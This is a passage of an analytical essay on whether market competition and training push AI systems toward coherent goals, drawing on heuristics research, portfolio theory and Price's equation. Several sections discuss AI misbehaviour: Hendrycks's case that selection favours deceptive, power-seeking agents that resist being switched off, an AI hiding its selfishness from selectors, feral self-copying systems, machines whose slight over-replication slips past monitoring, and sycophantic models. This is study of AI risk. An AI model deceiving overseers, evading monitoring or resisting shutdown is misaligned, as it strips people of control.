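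It can also be hard to tell whether selection caused a change in behavior. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation and advised the new agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the models may have tended to write more cooperative or less cooperative strategies with each generation, regardless of which agents had survived. A control group in which survival doesn't depend on performance would help separate the two explanations.

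## Why selection may favour robust rules of thumb

Suspicious Tit for Tat, which outlasted the Bayesian program in very short matches, is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. A heuristic can beat a rival that uses a model of the world to calculate the best action. This is because the rival has to estimate its model from limited data and spend resources on its calculations, and the world may change in ways the model leaves out.

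### Bias and variance

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, psychologists who study when heuristics work, fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000 and checked how well each curve predicted new observations. Curves that could bend more fitted the samples better. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted best, because more flexible curves also followed the chance ups and downs of the sampled days.

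The error of a prediction has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we draw many samples and fit a curve to each, bias is the gap between the average of these curves and the true pattern. Variance is how much the curves differ from sample to sample, and noise is what no curve could predict. In an invented town whose true pattern was a degree-3 curve, degree-2 curves predicted better than degree-10 curves because they varied much less from sample to sample, even though they could never match the pattern.

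Heuristics can win in the same way. Take-the-best is a rule for judging, for example, which of two cities is larger. It goes through clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, starting with the one that has been right most often. It decides by the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. Another rule, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each city and gives them all equal weight. Multiple regression, the standard method for working out how much weight each clue deserves, fitted the known cases best across 20 data sets, but both rules predicted new cases better. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

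These rules do not work best everywhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term ecological rationality for the match between a heuristic and its environment. They compared take-the-best with a version that also allows for overlap between clues. Take-the-best predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference. In early studies, tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, the clues overlapped and there were no more than ten cases for each clue.

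### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

Investing is a harder test for heuristics because it has a well-developed theory of optimization. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. His method requires the average return and variance of every asset and the correlations between their returns, all of which investors have to estimate from past data.

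*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. Across seven sets of monthly returns, no model was consistently better than 1/N. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives the following Sharpe ratios (the average return above the riskless rate, divided by its standard deviation).

| Assets | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method using the previous ten years | Equal shares |
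|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimizing with hindsight would have been far better than equal division, but an investor who had to rely on past data would have done much worse.

Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the money into that asset and bets 535% against the other. The true average return is still 8%, but the portfolio's volatility rises from 20% to 26%. This is an ordinary mistake, since ten years of data will typically produce a gap of about 0.9 percentage points between the two estimates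 by chance alone.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for values typical of US shares, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months. Average returns are the hardest part to estimate. With an annual volatility of 20%, reducing the standard error of an average return to one percentage point takes 400 years of data.

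Later studies have been more favourable to optimizers. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes optimizers' poor results to the short samples that investors use to estimate returns. It argues that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the estimates are more sensible. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats the original comparison with data up to 2023. An optimizing model had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study, though no model won on every data set.

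Markowitz's method did much better with more data. On US industry portfolios, Gelmini and Uberti found that it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 when it used only the last ten years of returns, and 0.39 when it used all the data up to each date. Equal division had a ratio of 0.22.

Equal division also has some theoretical support. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that it approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives all returns and the other risks average out. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, state that equal weights give the lowest variance exactly when every asset adds the same amount of risk to an equal mixture. They used this condition to combine 13 forecasts of US share returns. The best weights were close to equal for forecasts one month ahead,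 but optimized weights did better for forecasts a year or two ahead.

Selection should therefore favour equal division and similar rules where relevant data are scarce. Variance is much less of a problem for an AI system trained on millions of examples than for an investor with 120 months of returns. But wars and financial crashes are rare, so every competitor has few examples of them to learn from.

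### The cost of finding the best choice

Even with perfect estimates, an optimizer still has to find the best action. Omohundro counts the steps this takes. Suppose a system receives one of S possible inputs at each of T time steps, and responds each time with one of A possible actions. A straightforward calculation of the best plan takes on the order of

T × Sᵀ × Aᵀ steps

With ten possible inputs and ten possible actions, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could plan ten moves ahead in about 17 minutes. Planning twenty moves ahead would take it almost half a million times the age of the universe.

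Cleverer methods can often skip most of this work, but some problems are hard for every method. Computer scientists call a large class of these NP-hard. If a widely held conjecture is true, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a realistic time. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski showed that no general method can quickly find the action with the highest expected utility in every situation.

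This limit also applies to systems that only act as if they were maximizing. Defenders of rational models of the mind often compare people to birds, which fly without knowing aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine five things that acting "as if" calculating could mean, and find that none avoids the limit. Anything that reliably produces the best choice, whether a neural network or an evolved instinct, has solved the choice problem. Bales replies that a system could describe the world more coarsely, or come close to the best choice without always finding it. Programs do solve many large practical cases of NP-hard problems, which is compatible with the hardness proofs because those concern the worst cases.

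Following a good approximation can still lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a shopper has a £10 voucher that gives no change. Item A costs £6 and is worth 9 to her. Items B and C cost £5 each and are each worth 7. Her rule is to take the item with the most value per pound, then the next best she can still afford. She takes A and has too little left for anything else, so she gets 9 when she could have had 14 from B and C. If the price of A rises to £6.50, B and C offer more value per pound, so she takes both and gets 14. She could have afforded either basket both times, so no single ranking of the baskets can explain both choices.

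The shopper's rule only requires her to sort the goods. In the worst case, finding the best basket could mean comparing every possible one, and with 60 goods there are 2⁶⁰ baskets, more than a billion billion. She may well do better over a lifetime of shopping by using the rule and accepting an occasional mistake like this.

Making a system consistent also takes effort away from improving its other skills, though Bales thinks this trade-off might disappear if developers had enough resources to improve everything at once. He also suggests that greater intelligence could make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between options has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 groups of three that could form a preference cycle, while a hundred contain 161,700.

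Rich and colleagues argue that assembling a good set of heuristics for many situations is intractable for evolution. They find that evolving a maximizer would be tractable, presumably because the same method works everywhere, but the maximizer would be too slow to use. If they are right, selection will tend to leave heuristics that are good enough rather than the best possible.

### Designing for the worst case

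An optimizer with plenty of data and computing power can still fail if its model leaves something out. A cautious designer may therefore use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Engineers use a similar approach, called robust control, for machines whose response is uncertain. They set limits on how wrong the model could be, then pick the controller that performs best under the worst error within those limits.

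At each step, a ship's autopilot might command a turn equal to a fraction *k* of the error in the ship's heading. The designer's best guess is that the ship turns exactly as far as commanded, but depending on load and speed, it may turn anywhere from half as far to two and a half times as far. If *b* is the ratio of the actual turn to the commanded turn, each correction leaves a fraction |1 − *bk*| of the error.

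Setting *k* to 1 removes the whole error at once if the best guess is right. But if *b* is 2.5, an error of 10° becomes 15° in the other direction, then 22.5°, and the ship swings out of control. The designer can make the worst case as mild as possible by balancing the two extremes:

1 − 0.5*k* = 2.5*k* − 1, which gives *k* = 2/3

Within the limits the designer allowed for, the robust autopilot leaves no more than two-thirds of the error after each correction, so the ship always settles. In the expected conditions, it leaves a third of the error, whereas the other autopilot would leave none. Beyond those limits, the ship may not settle. For example, if it turned four times as far as it should, the robust autopilot would make it swing further with each correction.

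Planning for the worst does not guarantee good results. The 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues describes a maximin portfolio for investors who are unsure of their estimates. This portfolio is a mixture of Markowitz's portfolio and the one with the lowest estimated variance, and it did not beat equal division either. If uncertainty about the model is great enough, however, equal division is nearly the best choice, according to a 2012 result that Yuan and Zhou cite.

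### Bet-hedging

Evolution can produce caution without a designer. Suppose a desert plant lives for one year, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year. A dormant seed survives until the next year. The table shows how seed numbers change in lineages that differ only in the share of seeds that sprout each year.

| Share that sprouts | Wet year | Dry year | Average | After 10 wet and 10 dry years |
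|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | × 4 | × 0 | × 2 | Extinct |
| 80% | × 3.4 | × 0.2 | × 1.8 | × 0.02 |
| One third | × 2 | × 0.67 | × 1.33 | × 17.8 |
| None | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

The lineage whose seeds all sprout has the highest average success, but the first dry year wipes it out. The lineage that sprouts a third of its seeds does best in the long run because growth compounds, as it does for a bettor following the Kelly rule. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, because the lineage has lower average success in return for less variation from year to year.

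Bet-hedging helps here because all the seeds share one season's weather. If each seed's weather were independent, about half of those that sprouted would succeed every year, and a large lineage whose seeds all sprouted would double. A company that runs a thousand copies of one AI trader is in the same position as the desert plant, because a single crash could ruin them all.

A seed leaves two descendants on average if it sprouts and one if it waits, so a seed that maximized its own expected number of descendants would always sprout. Selection instead favours seeds that sprout at random with probability one third. Sprouting at random looks like a violation of independence, as the defender's random choice between the city and the airfield did, but it maximizes the expected logarithm of the lineage's size.

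### Whether a robust rule is itself an optimum

One-third is the best sprouting rate in this example, so selection has produced an optimum after all. Defenders of expected utility can reply in the same way to much of the evidence for heuristics. A system is boundedly optimal if it runs the program that does best on its machine in its environment. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea for AI in the 1990s, and Omohundro's idea of rationally shaped systems is similar. Resource rationality applies similar reasoning to people by weighing the value of a decision against the time and effort needed to reach it. If an exact calculation leads to a choice worth 95 but takes effort equivalent to 8, and a quick rule leads to one worth 90 and takes effort equivalent to 1, the quick rule is better by 89 to 87.

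Rich and colleagues quote an objection from Gigerenzer and two co-authors that optimization becomes harder with each added constraint. Working out which rule best balances the quality of its results against the effort it takes may be harder than working out the best action. Evolution or training could find that rule in advance, but the argument from intractability suggests that neither will do so reliably.

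Gigerenzer and Brighton also stress that heuristics can predict better even with unlimited computing power, so saving effort cannot be their only advantage. A Bayesian can reply that a heuristic's bias acts like prior knowledge. For example, an investor who starts out almost certain that all assets are alike will hold nearly equal shares until strong data change her mind. But DeMiguel and colleagues tested several Bayesian models, and these did not beat equal division either. The models may have started from poor assumptions, but knowing that good ones exist is little help to an investor who cannot identify them in advance.

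The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, is the most general form of this reply. It assumes a fixed list of possible states of the world and a fixed measure of loss. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state. If the list is finite and an agent may also choose between rules at random, then, under mild technical conditions, every undominated rule minimizes expected loss for some set of probabilities over the states. With infinitely many states and stronger conditions, every undominated rule either does this or is a limit of rules that do.

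For example, suppose there are two states. Rule X loses 0 in the first and 10 in the second, rule Y loses 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and rule Z loses the same amount in both. If Z loses 6, choosing between X and Y by coin toss dominates it, because the expected loss is only 5 in either state. If Z loses 4, nothing dominates it, and it is the best rule for anyone who puts the chance of the first state between 40% and 60%.

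The robust autopilot also fits the theorem. A designer minimizing the expected square of the remaining error would choose *k* = 2/3 if she thought the ship had a 5/6 chance of turning half as far as it should and a 1/6 chance of turning two and a half times as far as it should. Under those beliefs, the response that the actual designer thinks most likely has zero probability. The theorem therefore shows that some beliefs would justify a good rule, but not that anyone holds them.

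It also assumes a single measure of loss from the start, so it cannot show that an agent has one. It evaluates each rule as a whole. Suppose a company's AI system uses one heuristic to buy rain insurance at 0.60 for each 1 of cover, and another to sell it at 0.40. Either price could be reasonable, so neither heuristic need be dominated on its own, but together they lose 0.20 on each pair of contracts. Selection will remove the combination only if whatever does the selecting, such as the company, responds to the joint result and has a better alternative.

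### One goal or a set of rules

Consistent behaviour and a single internal goal do not always go together. The shopper with the voucher has a fixed scale of value, but her shortcut makes her choices inconsistent. Take-the-best has no such scale, yet its choices are consistent when every clue is a yes-or-no fact and none is missing. With four clues, it makes the same choices as a score that gives 8 points for the first clue, 4 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth, because the later clues combined can never outweigh an earlier one.

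The evidence for heuristics therefore counts more against exact maximization than against having a single goal. KataGo searches for winning moves but uses learned rules of thumb to judge which stones are safe. An AI system could similarly store one utility function and use shortcuts to pursue it.

But competition may never reveal whether a system has a goal of this kind. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He ends up where the ball lands, as if he had calculated its path. Suppose one robot follows this rule, and another has the goal of scoring points and works out that catching the ball achieves it. If they catch equally well, a league that selects for catches will keep both. If catches start to lose points, the second robot will stop catching, but the first will continue until somebody reprograms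 it.

Selection between the two robots should depend on how often the game's rules change. If they stay the same, the robot that uses the gaze rule is cheaper and has less that can go wrong. If they change every season, developing a new heuristic each time may cost more than building one robot that can adapt. The argument for building in the ability to pursue goals is stronger for general-purpose AI systems than for a machine with one job, because they face many kinds of task and have a great deal of data and computing power. Even then, the adaptable robot could take its goal from each season's rulebook. Competition would favour it for pursuing whatever goal it was given, without giving it a lasting utility function of its own.

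## Which level competition acts on in AI development

The league in the robot example keeps or drops whole robots. In the AI industry, competition can remove a company, a model, an agent built on the model, or a single running copy of that agent. Removing one doesn't always remove the others. A company can fail while another firm buys its best model and keeps using it, and a developer can retire a popular model to free up computers for the next one. Anyone who predicts that competition will make AI systems coherent therefore has to specify which units competition removes, and whether they are less coherent than the ones that stay.

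### What varies and what passes on

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the features that affect survival and reproduction. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that these conditions don't require genes or even life, so products and software can meet them too. How well they meet them depends on which unit is treated as the individual.

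| Unit | What varies | What passes on | What decides survival | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Staff, money, data, strategy | Know-how and working habits | Revenue and investment | Years |
| Models and products | Weights, training data, price, speed | Weights, or the data and methods used for the next model | Sales, running costs, the developer's plans | Months |
| Agent designs | Instructions, tools, control code | Text and code that people copy | Results and cost per task | Days or weeks |
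| Running copies | The conversation and notes so far | Usually nothing, sometimes the notes | Whether somebody stops the copy | Minutes to days |

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a finished model as the organism, and fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and next-generation training as reproduction. Changes to the architecture or the training data count as mutations, and adjustments within a single training run count as growth.

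In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Models from the same family had more traits in common than models from different families, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Developers seem to keep changing models in the same directions, since random changes would have made siblings drift apart. The traits came from the models' descriptions and metadata, so the study can't show whether preferences pass from one model to the next.

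Companies also copy each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix in this way. If one company finds a way to make its models more coherent and every rival adopts it, coherence will spread without any company failing. But once they have all adopted it, coherence can no longer affect which of them survives.

Selection often cannot act on running copies of a model, because they all have the same weights. A user who closes a bad conversation and continues a good one does not change the model. Selection can act if other copies inherit the notes that the copy in the good conversation wrote.

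### How an industry can compete hard and change little

George Price's 1970 equation measures how much selection changes the average of a trait. In an invented example, four AI companies begin the year with 100 customers each. Each company's AI has a coherence score, the percentage of its choices on a test that fit a single utility function. Companies A and B have cheaper, faster and more reliable AIs, so they win all the customers.

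| Company | Coherence score | Customers in January | Customers in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 190 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 210 |
| C | 72 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 78 | 100 | 0 |

Half the industry is gone, but the average customer's AI has improved only from a score of 75 to 75.25. If the customers had chosen by coherence, with 210 going to B and 190 to D, the average would have reached 79.05.

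When the total number of customers stays the same, Price's equation for companies with several products is

change in average score = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov_c(*w*, *z*)] + E[*w* × Δ*z*]

*W* is the number of customers a company has in December for each one it had in January, and *Z* is its average coherence score in January. Their covariance is positive if more coherent companies grow faster. For a single product, the same quantities are *w* and *z*, and Cov_c is their covariance among the products of one company. Δ*z* is the change in a product's own score over the year, and E is an average weighted by January customers.

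In the table, *W* is 1.9 for A, 2.1 for B and zero for the others, so the term for competition between companies is

(1.9 × 70 + 2.1 × 80)/4 − 1 × 75 = 0.25

Competition within a company can have the opposite effect. Suppose B's score of 80 is the average of a quick model that scores 76 and a slow one that scores 84, with 50 customers each. By December, 150 customers use the quick model and 60 use the slow one, so B has grown partly by selling its less coherent model. The covariance within B is −3.6, which lowers the industry's average score by 0.9.

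Now suppose that A and B also retrain their models during the year, which raises every score by 3 points. The total change is 0.25 − 0.9 + 3 = 2.35, so retraining accounts for more than all of the improvement. A and B may have retrained their models because they feared losing customers. If so, competition worked by changing what developers do, and the removal of C and D contributed almost nothing.

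The term for competition between companies is zero if their AI systems are equally coherent, as they would be if all four companies rented the same model from a supplier and used it in the same way. Competition could then put companies out of business for decades without making the surviving systems any more coherent.

### Traits that move together

Coherence could still correlate with sales if it tends to come with something customers want. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows that selection can strongly change a trait that no one pays for directly. In each run, twenty agents answered 25 rounds of arithmetic questions involving five-digit numbers. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work.

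Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule or their results.

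At the start, the agents got 37% of answers right. At that accuracy, an agent facing fines loses an average of 215 units a round, and it needs 80% to break even. After 25 rounds of fines, accuracy had reached 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell to 10% and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but writing out the working uses tokens, and this model makes more mistakes without it.

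The experiment also had a control group, which Vallinder and Hughes lacked. In this group the program removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, or rewording the prompts may improve accuracy by itself. Selection therefore clearly caused the collapse in the market that charged for tokens, but probably only part of the improvement in the other market.

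Something similar could happen to coherence. If models make more consistent choices when they reason at length, customers who pay for speed will select for less coherent agents, and customers who punish mistakes will select for more coherent ones. The experiment did not measure this. It does show that selection among agent designs can change agents without changing the underlying model. Every agent used the same model weights throughout, so restoring the original prompt would have undone all 25 rounds of selection.

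### Selfish agents and domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will therefore favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Companies and governments under pressure will adopt whichever agents do best against their rivals. An agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and agents that people find hard to switch off will outlast the others. Hendrycks expects that after many rounds of selection, the remaining agents will deceive people and seek power.

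This is a prediction about what agents will do and want, and it doesn't require them to become more coherent. An agent that breaks the law whenever it is safe may have just as many circular preferences as one that never does.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but think those conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs also meet them, yet many breeds are obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. People decided what to build, test and release on the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with some idea of what their changes would do, whereas in the wild GPT-4 would have had to copy itself and compete.

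Domestication does not guarantee safety, they point out, because people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines. The outcome depends on what the breeders want. Competition between breeders need not make the results more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

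I find this convincing about who does the selecting today, but less reassuring about traits that the selectors can't see. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a customer may never come across an AI system's circular preferences. In reply to a similar worry about opaque systems, Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity. They add that the results sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. People noticed the poison because it made them ill. Selection by foresighted people should remove the inconsistencies that cause a loss somebody traces back to them, and leave the rest.

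An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. They are right, but selfishness might arise by accident in training, and selection by people might then fail to remove it. They accept that this could be catastrophic, though they don't count it as natural selection.

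They also agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous in one case, where the systems have gone feral, meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would have no owner to cover their losses or correct their mistakes, so an inconsistency that wasted resources might harm them more directly than it would a commercial product. But plenty of animals thrive with fixed responses, and a feral program that was good at copying itself could waste a good deal and still spread.

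In 2026 the argument turned to how close uncontrolled evolution of AI is. In a paper on evolvable AI (abstract on The Living Library), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes today's methods for evolving prompts and models as breeding, because people define the benchmarks and control each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that he agrees with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution but disagrees about how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off affordable measures against serious harm. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have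 complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

The two scenarios can be hard to tell apart. In the simulated arithmetic market, people wrote the payment rules, but nobody chose the prompts that survived or wanted agents that got nine answers in ten wrong. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become evolvable. They would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model. That seems sensible, because a model with fixed weights can be part of a system that evolves.

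### Machines that make more machines

Boudry and Friederich's argument relies on selectors being able to recognize what they are selecting. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model a competitive market in which buyers can't quite do this. Machines in their economy use electricity to make either consumer goods or more machines. A machine's software fixes how many copies it makes before it makes any consumer goods, and the copies carry the same software. Production uses up every machine, so in equilibrium each one makes exactly one replacement.

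Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for such machines. Firms then have no reason to buy the electricity to produce so many, so the faulty line does not spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty line grows 1% more than the others in every generation. Ely and Szentes prove that in that case the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines, leaving people with nothing to consume.

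They find the same outcome when buyers have very good information that falls just short of perfect. Suppose buyers see a reading of how many machines a firm made, with an error of at most *a*. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1 + *a*, so anything higher is suspicious. Even if buyers destroy all the machines from any firm with a suspicious reading, a line that makes *h* copies grows in each generation by a factor of at least

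*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

*G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is *x* or less. Let *a* be 0.1, and suppose the probability density of larger errors falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading one time in eight. Its factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or 0.92, so destroying the suspicious machines would make this line die out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only one time in 200. Its factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so this smaller deviation survives the monitoring, and after 1,000 generations the line will have grown about 140-fold.

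The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give a suspicious reading one time in 20. Destroying the machines that give suspicious readings would then shrink the line, because 1.01 × 0.95 is less than 1.

The model also assumes that people can't change a machine's software and that every machine passes on its own errors. Companies today start new copies of an AI system from a stored original, so a fault in one running copy isn't passed on to new ones. The model fits better where AI systems help to create their successors, and Ely and Szentes mention using AI to train AI as an example. Even there, it gives no reason to expect coherence, because the winning machines differ from the others only in how many copies they make.

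### Pressure that doesn't depend on any one competitor

Competition can also push an industry in one direction without favouring any particular trait inside its AI systems. In 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch discussed this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

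Critch tells several versions of a story about an economy he calls the Production Web. Companies first use AI to replace their managers in one version and their engineers in another. In some versions the automated companies stop using banks, and in another the banks automate to keep up. Each time, companies that are slow to automate fall behind, while the automated ones trade increasingly with each other and end up consuming resources that people need to live. Critch describes the pressure to produce as a control loop that replaces slow methods with faster ones, whoever is using them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, suggests in a comment posted as tkgilbert that market roles, such as producer and consumer, may explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

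If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one AI system may achieve little, because another will take over its role. He recommends making AI systems care about people and reducing the competitive pressure.

The stories are illustrations, and they leave a gap, because a company can invest as efficiently as its rivals and still pay its profits to people who spend them on ordinary human purposes. Critch partly fills this gap by supposing that training has given the companies' software opaque objectives that merely produced good business results early on. Whether or not the stories are plausible, the example of the walkers shows that a group can keep heading for one outcome without its members being especially consistent. An industry's relentless expansion of production would therefore not show that its AI systems were coherent, just as consistent market prices don't show that the traders are.

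### What customers pay for

Customers reward products partly for how they interact with them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days after widespread complaints. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users said they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Users' attachment kept the model available for about six more months, but OpenAI followed its own plans and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

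*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites two studies that suggest this is a general problem. Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing models for human approval produces flattery at the expense of accuracy. El and Zou found that models trained to compete with each other to win over audiences also behaved more harmfully.

A flattering assistant might tell each of two business partners, in separate conversations, that his or her plan is the better one. This contradicts any preference the assistant has between the plans, but it is coherent if the assistant's only goal is to please whoever is asking. The partners will be equally satisfied in either case unless they compare what they were told.

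Businesses often want an AI system to give the same answer whenever it gets the same question. An insurer, for example, does not want its claims software to accept a claim on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday. Although this repeatability sounds like coherence, a system can have either property without the other. A shopping assistant that always recommends laptop A over B, B over C, and C over A passes any test of repeatability, but its preferences are circular. An assistant that considers A and B equally good may recommend A one day and B the next, which fails the test but violates no axiom of rational choice.

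Tests that reword the same question come closer. An agent that prefers A to B under one description and B to A under another could end up paying to swap them back and forth. But the assistant with the circular preferences could also pass these tests, because it may give the same three answers however the customer words the questions.

Customers have a more direct reason to pay for coherence when an agent spends their money. Suppose a purchasing agent handles £1 million a year and wastes 0.1% of it through inconsistent choices. A rival agent wastes nothing but costs £5,000 a year more. The customer is better off keeping the inconsistent agent, which wastes only £1,000. If the same agent handled £100 million, it would waste £100,000, and switching would be worthwhile. The customer would still have to notice the waste, and a loss of one pound in a thousand is easy to miss among ordinary price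 changes.

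## What training rewards and penalises

A program that adds up an agent's spending after every attempt will record a loss of one pound in a thousand, which a customer may overlook. Developers can run it millions of times before anyone buys the agent. Training also changes a model's weights directly, whereas competition between companies affects the weights only through developers' decisions.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

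In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two produce working programs, which score 1, and six produce faulty ones, which score 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with that average. It makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the working attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. The algorithm uses only the scores and does not separately check whether the model's preferences are consistent.

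*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as selection, because a training loop can run many instances of a model, carry forward those that earn a reward and drop the rest. It sums up any such process by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. An automated scorer that checks only whether a task is finished will reward finishing it every time, even when a person would have objected to how the agent did it. An inconsistency affects this kind of selection only if it changes how often the model earns a reward.

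*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to training. In its simplest experiment, a program learned to choose from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended on an action's quality and ignored a second trait that some actions had. The trait became more common when it tended to go with high quality, and less common when it tended to go with low quality. If no available action had the trait, training could not change how common it was. Consistency could spread the same way, without anyone rewarding it, wherever consistent actions also tend to be high-quality.

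### What happens to a circular trader

Suppose a developer trains the printer-buying agent, which will pay £10 for each swap round a circle of three models. At first it goes round the circle in 80% of attempts and refuses the swaps in the other 20%. It starts each attempt with £100, and its score is the money it has left, so it scores 70 for going round and 100 for refusing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each round of training multiply the probability of a behaviour by its score divided by the average score. The average is 76, so after one round the probability of going round the circle is

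0.8 × 70/76 = 0.74

After ten rounds it is 10%. The table shows what happens after twenty rounds under this rule and three alternatives.

| What happens in training | Score for going round | Score for refusing | Chance of going round after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps occur, and the grader counts money | 70 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Swaps occur, but the grader checks only for a working printer | 100 | 100 | 80% |
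| Swaps occur, and the grader ignores money but adds 10 points per deal | 130 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Nobody offers the swaps | – | – | 80% |

The agent starts with the same circular preferences in every row. Training removes the waste only in the first row, and makes it almost certain in the third.

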